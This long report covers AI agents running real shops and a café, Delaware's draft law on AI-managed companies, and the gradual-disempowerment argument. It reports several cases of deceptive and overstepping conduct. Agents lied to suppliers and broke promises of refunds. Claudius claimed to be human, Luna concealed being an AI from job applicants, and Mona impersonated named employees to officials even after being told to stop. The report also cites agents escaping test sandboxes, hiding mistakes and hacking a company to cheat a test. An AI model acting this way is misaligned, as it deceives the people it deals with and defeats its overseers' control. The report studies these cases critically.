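The founders started with a simulation. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, a model gets $500 and an imaginary vending machine. It has to order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily $2 fee. The best model then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But some of the model's runs failed badly. In one, it decided to close the business, noticed that the $2 fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

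A later version of the test lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. Gemini 3 Pro led it in November 2025 with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs thought a good player could make roughly $63,000. The agents' conduct did not improve with their scores. According to WTOP News' *The barista is human* (2026), an Associated Press report, an agent in the simulation promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

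Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real goods in 2025. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Anthropic thought the training that makes models helpful might be partly to blame, because Claudius made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. For the second phase, the companies installed a newer model, gave it software for tracking customers and stock, and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The shop became profitable and expanded to New York and London.

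The AI chief executive was probably not the main reason. By Anthropic's count, it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A supervisor built on the same kind of model as the agent it supervises is likely to have the same weakness. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also talked a similar machine into giving away its whole inventory.

### What Luna controlled

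Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits, and put $100,000 in a bank account. It gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit.

Luna did most of the remaining work. It found painters through the review site Yelp, briefed them by phone and paid them. It designed a logo, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, advertised for staff and interviewed them. It watches the shop through security cameras and messages the staff on the workplace chat service Slack. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes the agent ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranging to sell art on commission and changing the rota in one week, without human approval. Luna refers broken tools and strategic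 doubts to "the Board", meaning people at Andon Labs. What reporters saw in the shop mostly agrees with the post, which is weak evidence on its own because the agent is describing its own independence.

The staff do not always obey Luna. One clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores an order to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said, with an AI that has a checklist. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes the interview, adds that he considers Luna a decent manager. By his account, Luna has the formal right to give orders, but he decides which of them make sense.

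He has much less freedom over sales. The founders left out price tags so that customers would have to ask Luna for prices by telephone. John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline. The employee could not take cash or a card, as a clerk in an ordinary shop would, because nobody had authorised him to. The pair then spent about two weeks emailing Luna about payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

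### What the shop earned and lost

The shop lost $13,000 within about two weeks of opening, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted as The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). In May Luna estimated that the shop cost $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000. By September the shop had taken in about $20,000 in five months, according to the German retail site etailment. That is $4,000 a month, so either Luna's estimate was too high or sales had fallen. Etailment also reported that Andon Labs' bill from Anthropic for running Luna was about $20,000.

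The shop had about $60,000 left by then, although some reports give that figure as its loss. An SFGate reporter who visited in September wrote that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, and etailment also reports a little over $60,000 remaining. Both figures come from press reports rather than published accounts, and they seem to leave out some costs. If the shop began with $100,000, took in $20,000 from sales and still had $60,000, it had spent $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and the other $22,500 would barely cover one full-time worker at the $22 an hour that Luna pays, before any stock or painting. Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some of the costs from other funds, so the true loss is probably well above $40,000.

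Luna made some expensive mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. It bought far too many candles, and priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the usual price is $25. In April it muddled the rota so badly that the shop closed for three days. That month it also told KTVU that the shop could turn a profit in three months (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The founders called this unlikely, and the shop did not turn a profit in that time.

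It is hard to tell how much of the loss is Luna's fault. The founders chose the street, the rent and the telephone, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. According to a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, Luna calculated that the shop must take about $500 a day to break even. It has averaged roughly $130. A good shopkeeper would have stocked something other than candles and paperbacks, but might also have struggled to sell $500 of them a day to customers who have to telephone for the price.

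### A lenient boss

Luna offered some applicants a job after one phone call of five to fifteen minutes, and turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It told someone at Andon Labs that disclosing this would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

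Felix Johnson, the store lead, earned $24 an hour, and two women earned $22. Luna said that Johnson had more experience. It offered no health benefits and was careless with privacy, once posting a salary publicly. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff, guarantees their pay and handles personnel matters, such as paying people for shifts that Luna cancels. It has also intervened several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees themselves were attentive to it.

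The arrangement was mostly pleasant for the staff. Luna granted requests for time off and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. It told one person who was running late that anyone waiting outside would survive for a few minutes. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), one employee called the job the easiest he had ever had.

This leniency resembles Claudius's discounts and may have the same cause. Petersson likes the way Luna treats people, but he notes that more ruthless models made more money in tests. An owner who cares mainly about profit would therefore have a reason to choose one of those.

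### The dismissal in August

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. To the company's knowledge, no AI boss had done so before. The events behind the announcement took months:

1. Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna gave reminders and arranged extra training but did not apply the policy, because the handbook had dropped out of its working memory.
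3. People at Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the rules, and then to consider whether this employee was really the right fit.
4. Luna recommended a formal warning. After what MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* calls further guidance, it recommended dismissal.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

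Luna made the first of these decisions itself, since it chose the policy without being told what to put in it. For months afterwards it had the right to enforce the policy but did not, and the employee seems to have noticed. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) recounts that when Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, the employee went anyway.

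Andon Labs held most of the authority over the dismissal. Its staff raised the question, and they suggested the answer by asking Luna whether the employee was "really the right fit". When Luna chose the milder option, they gave it more guidance. They also had the attendance record and could have refused to approve the dismissal, so their review was real. Petersson said that Andon Labs would block an illegal or unethical decision, and that he thought this one was neither. That standard is fairly easy to meet, so if Luna had raised the matter itself, a review of this kind would have left it with most of the effective authority.

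Andon Labs then replayed the situation with other models. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the most advanced models would have made the same decision and that weaker ones were more hesitant. A replay that starts after the hint mostly tests how well a model responds to it. Starting with the first late arrival and counting how many more each model lets pass would be more informative. Petersson thinks a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner.

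The claim to be first also depends on who counts as an employee and what counts as a boss. Uber's software was removing drivers from its platform years earlier, sometimes with no human involved. It had more power than Luna to end someone's work, though it could not have written a staff handbook or chosen a mural.

Luna then moved fast to fill the vacancy. It recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

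### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. Its agent, Mona, initially used Google's Gemini model and had instructions to run the café profitably, be friendly, and work out the details itself. Mona obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers, and hired two baristas.

Mona's main obstacle at first was that an AI agent cannot have a BankID, the digital identity that Swedes use to sign contracts and deal with the authorities. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona therefore chose suppliers that did not ask for one, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. People had to do the tasks that required BankID, such as registering the business and filing tax returns. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it wrote to officials in the name of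 an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that they would take a human more seriously. Its colleagues told it to stop, but it then used another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona may have forgotten the order rather than defied it, but either way the identity check limited its authority more reliably than its instructions did.

Mona's purchasing was worse than Luna's. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilos of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called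 the "Hall of Shame". On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the café had no sandwiches to sell.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order falls outside the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. The Star's *The barista is human* (2026), a reprint of the Associated Press report, quotes her explanation and a barista's view that middle managers are the ones who should worry about their jobs.

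Sales came to about $1,070 in the first week and had passed $5,700 by the middle of May, when less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Much of the money had gone on one-off costs, and Andon Labs hoped that the café would settle down and start making a profit. It has not, even though the company has since changed the model behind Mona. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported on 12 November that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten customers spending $7 each would bring in $70 a day, less than half the average of the first week. The early visitors came partly out of curiosity about a café run by an AI, and one visit is enough to satisfy most people's curiosity.

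Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Whoever registered the business would probably be legally to blame, since Mona could not register anything. It would be harder to determine which person should have noticed that the agent was ordering the wrong food.

### Two ways to read the results

A pessimist could say that agents can do most of the tasks involved in running a business and still fail to run one successfully. Luna and Mona found contractors, dealt with suppliers, completed paperwork and hired competent people, which many first-time shopkeepers would find difficult, but neither has made a profit. In a business, one task done badly can undermine several others. When Luna lost the rota, for example, the shop was closed, so its stock and prices made no difference.

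An agent can look capable at every task and still fail as a manager, because small error rates add up. Suppose a week's trading depends on twenty tasks, and any one of them can ruin it. An agent that gets each task right 95% of the time has a good week only 36% of the time, since 0.95 to the twentieth power is 0.36. At 99% per task, it has a good week 82% of the time. The calculation assumes that nobody repairs a mistake, although the baristas do repair some. It also gives a reason for optimism, because a modest gain in reliability could quite suddenly turn a failing manager into an adequate one.

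The optimist mainly argues that the worst failures came from poor memory, which engineers can fix. Luna lost a handbook, and Mona lost track of its orders. A list of past purchases would have prevented many of Mona's mistakes, and Project Vend improved after Claudius got software to track stock and customers.

Memory explains only some of these failures. Recognising that a kitchen without a stove can't boil eggs doesn't require remembering anything. The original Vending-Bench study found no clear link between a model's breakdowns and when its context window filled up, and concluded that memory limits were not the cause. The models it tested are now old, but the finding is a reason not to expect a larger memory to prevent every failure. After Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic was still recording worrying naivety about contracts, security threats and impostors.

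Cheaper models would help the café more than the shop. If Mona's running costs fell by 90%, the café would no longer spend all its takings on the model on a slow day, though it would still have to pay two baristas. If Luna cost nothing, Andon Labs would save about $4,000 a month, but the shop's rent of $7,500 would still exceed its sales of $4,000. The shop's larger problem is that few people want the products Luna was responsible for choosing.

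The optimists are probably right about bookkeeping, ordering and rotas, where mistakes are easy to detect and ordinary software can catch many of them. They have less evidence about judgement. A model that could stock a shop with things people want, and notice by June if it had not, would be a much better manager than Luna, but neither trial has yet produced one.

### Publicity and the founders' forecast

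Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs, though he adds that it could be a sign of what is coming to ordinary businesses. SFGate's reporter complains that Luna still needs people to rubber-stamp its decisions and that the experiment was not set up to give proper results. The founders reply that they never expected the shop to make money. They say AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and that they would rather run the first ones themselves and monitor every interaction.

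Andon Labs now has a product to promote, having opened a waiting list in September 2026 for Pion, an agent meant to run any company autonomously. Yet it has also publicised the exploding eggs, the forgotten handbook and its own part in the dismissal, which a simple advertisement would have left out. Andon Labs still chooses which episodes to report, however. A complete log, with each human intervention marked, would let outsiders work out how much of the shop Luna really runs.

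Petersson forecasts that AI will run companies completely and employ people, but he gives no date or probability. On its Y Combinator recruitment page, *Andon Labs*, the company expects that by 2027 models will be useful without the software that companies now build around them, except for safety protocols. Claudius improved in its second phase, when it had better tools as well as a better model, which suggests that the surrounding software still mattered a great deal in 2025.

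In July 2026 another start-up, Skyfall AI, set out a bolder plan to buy an existing company and give it an AI chief executive. That could be a better experiment than a new shop, because an established company has customers, staff and accounts from before the change to compare with. The owner could still dismiss the AI, as it could any other chief executive. A full year of results could not be available before the second half of 2027, so for now the plan mainly shows that Skyfall is confident an AI can do the job.

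The founders' forecast could be tested earlier at Andon Market. Backlund hopes to keep Luna running for the whole three-year lease and to try new models as they come out. A reasonable test would be whether, before the lease ends in 2029, the shop covers its rent, wages and model costs from sales for twelve consecutive months without anyone at Andon Labs prompting a decision. Passing would show that an agent can run a small business, but it would not make the agent an employer, because Andon Labs would still hold the contracts and the bank account.

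## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

Andon Labs holds the contracts and the bank account for Luna's shop because the law does not treat an AI agent as a person. The law does treat a company as a person, and since the mid-2010s some lawyers have argued that software could control a company by itself. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, is now considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies openly, for a trial period and under supervision.

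### A company with no members

The older argument comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. It relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern (2021), in *Business Law Beyond Business*, cites Delaware's declared policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" in such companies. An LLC can also own property, make contracts and sue. A founder could combine these features in four steps:

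1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She resigns.
4. If the company survives without members, the agreement still binds it, and the program controls a legal person with nobody above it.

The main objection is to the fourth step, because LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has no members. Delaware's does so unless the last member's representative agrees to continue the company, normally within 90 days. Bayern answered that the operating agreement may be able to override this rule in some states, and that two LLCs could each become the sole member of the other, so neither would lack a member. Both answers depend on judges reading the statutes very literally. Legislators wrote the statutes for businesses that people own, and a judge would have good reason to wind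 up two companies owned only by each other, or to treat the founder as the real owner. No court appears to have ruled on such a company.

John Nay, founder of the legal technology company Norm AI, took up the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 *Science* article written with the legal scholar Daniel Gervais. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises the article as claiming that nothing in several states' law "clearly prevents" an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. That is weaker than saying the law allows it. Nay's co-author on the 2026 piece, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, is Delaware's Secretary of State. She had earlier told the state's AI Commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC there, and Government Technology reports that she pointed to the "human touches"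 in the state's rules. The two views are compatible because a human founds the company in Bayern's argument, but anyone relying on that argument would be taking a large legal risk.

### What the draft would create

In July 2025 Delaware's governor signed a resolution directing the AI Commission to work on a "sandbox", a trial in which selected companies operate under relaxed rules and official supervision. Delaware News (2025) listed corporate governance, health care and financial services among the fields it might cover. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, would create a new legal person called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

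An AIC has one member, which owns it, and one manager, which must be an AI agent. It needs no board, officers or employees. The member can be a living person or a Delaware corporation, LLC, partnership or trust. But only organisations may apply during the trial, so a person who wanted an AIC would first have to form an ordinary company to own it. The member must also name a human representative whom officials and courts can contact.

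These rules block both of Bayern's routes. An AIC without a member dissolves, whatever its operating agreement provides, and one AIC may not be the member of another. However, an ordinary LLC can be the member, and the draft does not prohibit an AIC from owning that LLC. The committee that admits companies to the trial would have to spot such a loop and refuse it.

An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering financial services, but the June text is narrower and would allow, for example, a company that trades shares. A stricter limit is that AICs may test their business only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as organisations, so Luna could not sell a mug to a passer-by. An AIC's decisions could still affect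 people who never deal with it. If a property company hired an AIC to screen tenants, the AIC would have a single customer but might turn away hundreds of applicants.

The trial would last 30 months, each company would have at most 24 months to complete its test, and the Act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it. Only companies registered within the first six months could therefore be sure of having the full 24 months.

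### What the agent is presumed to know and intend

Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to apply when the decision-maker is a program. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended whatever it did and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

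Suppose an AIC's agent reads a report that a cleaning fluid burns skin, and the AIC then sells the fluid to a hotel chain. A human manager might say he had forgotten the report. The AIC could hardly use that excuse, even if its agent loses track of old documents, as Luna did with its staff handbook.

The words "can derive" may be too broad. A model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts if someone asks it the right question, including many that no manager would think to look up. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary from a Canadian law firm, says it is uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice. The presumptions apply only against the agent and the AIC, so a victim who wanted to hold the member liable would still have to show what the member itself had done or should have known.

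### Who can overrule the agent

The agent runs the business day to day, and the operating agreement cannot take that role away from it. The agent must follow the agreement and keep a signed record of every action. It can also decide to pay profits to the member, as long as enough capital remains in the company.

The member still has final control. The member designates the agent and may change its "structure, abilities, and training" at any time, and needs to amend the operating agreement only if the change would make the agreement's description of the agent incorrect. The member can also rewrite the company's statement of purpose, which limits what the agent may do, and can dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC has no manager, the member runs the business and has 30 days to designate a new one. The draft has no separate clause on dismissing an agent, but the member hardly needs one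 because it can retrain the agent at any time.

Some public descriptions of the bill overstate the agent's power. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the bill's text, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

However, contracts that the agent has already signed still bind the company after the member replaces the agent, and membership alone does not entitle anyone to act for the AIC. The AI agent's delegated authority would be revocable but still formally firmer than SKAI's on its Kazakh board, because a statute would recognise the agent's decisions as the company's own.

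Every applicant would have to swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent at the end of the trial, or earlier if officials suspend or revoke its participation. The Secretary of State, or someone she designates, could order an AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the law or harming the state's interests. The owner could appeal only to the committee that runs the trial, which the Secretary would chair. The Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or a designee, would also have a vote on that committee, even though disputes about AICs would go to the Court of Chancery and could then reach the Supreme Court.

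### How much money an AIC must hold

A company with no money can injure people at no cost to its owner, so the draft requires an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for its kind of business, and pay its debts on time. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum capital amount set by the Secretary of State, and its cash and similar holdings must at least equal that minimum. The draft gives no figure for the minimum.

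In an invented example, the minimum is $250,000, and an AIC has assets of $900,000, including $200,000 in cash, and owes $500,000. It passes the asset test because $900,000 is more than $750,000, the sum of its debts and the minimum. It fails the cash test because its cash is $50,000 below the minimum. The member would have to pay in the difference, or the agent could sell assets to raise it. Until one of them acted, the company could not pay out profits, a creditor could ask a court to dissolve it, and the member would lose part of its legal protection.

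John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who drafted most of the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the trial was to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. The member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it owns the company. If the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, nobody can hold the member liable solely on the ground that the AIC was its instrument or agent. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

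### Whether the shield would work

According to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*, the business law specialist Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The bill's wording gives at least two reasons to doubt that it would.

One problem is that two sections conflict. The first frees the member from the AIC's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise". The second obliges the member to keep contributing whatever the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this. Suppose the member in the invented example pays in $50,000, so that the AIC has assets of $950,000, and the agent then makes a mistake that costs a customer $3 million. The AIC now owes $3.5 million in total. If the first section prevails, the creditors share $950,000 and get about 27 cents for each dollar they are owed. If the second applies as written,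 the AIC needs assets of more than $3.75 million, so the customer could try to make the member pay in over $2.8 million. A judge would have to decide which section prevails, and therefore whether the creditors or the member would bear most of the loss.

The other ground is that the draft lets other laws hold a member responsible for its own conduct. The customer could argue that the member chose an unsuitable agent or trained it carelessly. Since the member keeps the power to alter the agent, it could not easily deny having influenced the agent's behaviour. The draft also defines a "willful" violation to include cases where someone should have known that the conduct was prohibited, which makes the shield easy to lose.

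Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects the opposite problem. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, which takes his remarks from the *Financial Times*, reports that he foresees "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed justification. He could be right even if the AIC's own shield fails to protect its member, because the member in the trial must itself be an organisation and will often be a company with limited liability. A customer who won $2.8 million from the member might find that it too had very little money. To guard against this, the draft asks applicants to prove that they have enough capital when they apply, but it sets no continuing test for the member like the one for the AIC.

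### The case for a new kind of company

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that companies will use autonomous agents whatever legislators do, and that a legal form would make an agent's conduct visible and provide "a defined target" for damages. If no American state offers one, they say, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that courts cannot reach. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told a meeting in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving agents access to stock trading platforms. He said nobody was clearly accountable when things went wrong.

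The argument is stronger on visibility than on the threat of moving offshore. An agent that pays from a blockchain wallet can be almost impossible to trace to an owner. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its owner's name and contact details, its registration number, the end date of its trial and where to complain. This would help suppliers who want to know whom to sue. But owners who wish to stay hidden would not apply, just as they would not install the regulators' kill switch that Benedict proposed. The offshore threat is also a weak reason for this bill, since an owner who would evade ordinary company law has no obvious reason to prefer a law with a capital test, an activity log and a committee. Morgan Stanley is a large regulated bank that anyone can sue.

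Arbel and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious case for what they call the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would solve two problems of identity. The first is how to tie an AI's actions to a human owner, which registration does. The second, harder problem is that a law can deter only something with lasting goals and something to lose, but an AI system may exist as many copies or change from one month to the next. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp to solve this by owning the computing power and other resources its AIs need. The AIs in control would then share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so companies with coherent goals would emerge. These companies could respond to the threat of having to pay damages much as human businesses do.

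Delaware's draft would test the first idea far better than the second. Its agent cannot decide who shares control, because the member can replace or retrain it at will. If the threat of losing money makes an AIC more careful, that is most likely because its owner adjusted the agent to protect the investment. An A-corp would work as Arbel and colleagues intend only if agents had lasting control of resources, and a legislator worried about losing control of AI might well regard that as the danger to prevent.

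### The case against

David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and warned of "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. An ordinary LLC already has limited liability and can use an AI agent for most of its work while a human remains in charge. The AIC adds a clear statement that an agent may be the manager, and it lets applicants ask for exemptions from particular state statutes, regulations or licences. Callahan and Allan Kyle, a fellow member of the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which exemptions applicants would want. Supporters of the bill could answer Hoffman by listing companies that had tried to use an agent as manager and found that the law stopped them, but they do not seem to have done so.

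Another objection is that damages alone deter less than people suppose. An agent has no career to lose, whereas human managers, according to critics summarised by Fasken, also fear for their reputations and jobs, may go to prison, and have consciences. The draft keeps some deterrence, because criminal and consumer law still apply and the owner's capital is at risk. But an owner who has invested $250,000 and believes that the liability shield works would rationally take risks that could cost others millions. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told Delaware Public Media that the liability protections would "encourage riskier models to be used".

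Losses above an AIC's capital fall on whoever suffered them, or on the public. Fasken notes the fear that taxpayers could end up paying for the clean-up, and asks whether riskier businesses should need more capital, insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. The June draft requires sufficient capital for the business in question and allows the committee to impose conditions on an applicant, so officials could ask for more, but they don't have to. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world.

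Oversight also depends on whether officials can trust the record of what an agent did. WHYY describes incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments, hid mistakes and, in July 2026, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to try to cheat on a test. Callahan replied that those were failures of technical sandboxes, whereas Delaware proposes a legal one: "The difference is like a firewall and a fire code." The distinction is sound, but a fire code works because inspectors can examine the building themselves. Under the June text, the agent writes its own activity record. The Secretary of State may inspect that record, but the text does not require a second one that the agent cannot alter.

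Later accounts describe two stronger safeguards that are not in the June draft. State representative Krista Griffith, who helped to develop the proposal, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs. Fasken describes limits encoded in the agent, which the agent would have to check before acting. These requirements may be in a newer version of the bill, or they may only be expected to appear in the committee's rules, which the committee could change without a vote in the legislature.

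### Who stands to gain

Many of the people promoting the bill could benefit from it. Nay's company, which builds legal rules into AI systems, leads the partnership that is developing the framework for industry. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September 2026. Callahan and Kyle are partners in an AI consulting business. Zeberkiewicz's firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, advises companies on Delaware law, although it points out that practising lawyers have always helped to write the state's company statutes. This doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly, and people who understand both AI and company law are likely to work in one of those fields. But their interests are a good reason to seek evidence of demand from other people.

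The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* traces the public plan to the commentary by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members, set the minimum capital and have the power to shut companies down. She told the AI Commission that a successful new form would be "really a huge benefit" to the state's income. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away. The trial itself would earn very little. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 20,000 of them would add only 1% to that $2 billion. Substantial revenue would come only if Delaware made the form permanent and businesses from other states adopted it, so the officials judging the trial would have an interest in declaring it a success.

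Outsiders would find it hard to check their judgement. Under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover the records that companies submit. The committee must publish a final report, but it chooses which test results to include.

### Where the bill stands

Nobody has introduced the draft in the legislature. Griffith said at the end of October that the AI Commission still had questions and had not sent it to the governor or legislators. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the draft was still pending on 19 November. Legislators return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, so a minority could block it.

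On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer to provide documents about the plan by 9 November. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that Comer feared the plan would shield powerful AI companies and allow "regulatory capture", in which hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors. Five days before an election, Meyer, a Democrat, told reporters that the timing of the request was political. Burns, also a Democrat, shares some of Comer's concern. He also warned that Delaware could lose its whole business of registering companies if Congress took over company law.

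### States that have chosen the opposite course

Idaho and Utah have already legislated against AI personhood. Idaho's statute, in force since July 2022, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, objects and features of the environment. Utah's, in force since May 2024, forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for a similar list that includes AI, plants and the weather. Oklahoma legislators introduced a bill against AI personhood for the 2026 session.

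These measures might not affect an AIC. Under Delaware's draft, the company is the legal person and the agent only manages it. A Utah court could refuse to treat the agent as a person and still enforce the company's contracts, as it does for any other company.

Bills in Missouri and Ohio address management by AI more directly. Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, introduced in 2025, would have barred AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors, officers or managers. It did not pass before that year's session ended. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, contains a similar ban and will lapse if it does not pass before the legislative session ends on 31 December 2026. A state with such a ban might have trouble applying it to an AIC from Delaware, because American courts normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state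 where it was formed.

A Delaware law, effective from April 2026, prevents AI agents from holding licences as nurses or physicians, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An AIC could manage a clinic's accounts if the committee approved, but its agent could not work there as a nurse or physician.

California instead regulates what defendants may argue. Since 1 January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend the case by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it. The rule complements Delaware's presumptions about knowledge and intent, since both stop a company from blaming its software. It would do less against the owner of an AIC, who could instead use the traditional limited-liability defence that a separate company caused the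 harm.

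## The argument that institutions will hand over control step by step

Under Delaware's draft law, the owner of an AI-managed company could retrain its manager at any time, but might never do so if retraining would lose the company money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to whole societies, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Companies and ministries would hand AI one decision after another because it could make each one faster or more cheaply. Eventually these institutions would no longer need people and would have little reason to serve them. The paper calls the risk substantial but gives no date or probability of its own.

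### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why governments and markets give most people a good deal of what they want. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people in order to function. Shops sell coffee because workers have wages to spend on it. Governments pay for schools partly because skilled workers bring in more tax. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. This dependence may matter more than elections, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

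AI could end states' dependence on their citizens. For over a century, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American economic output. If AI systems did most of the work, that money would go to whoever owned them, and governments would tax AI profits instead of wages. Governments could also use software to run surveillance and drones, without relying on police and soldiers who might refuse orders. The closest existing comparison is states that live mainly on oil income, which depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army while giving everyone else little say.

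Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large income that does not come from taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so it has never faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Competition would speed up the change. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to one that did not, and a government that kept people in charge of defence or economic planning might fall behind its rivals.

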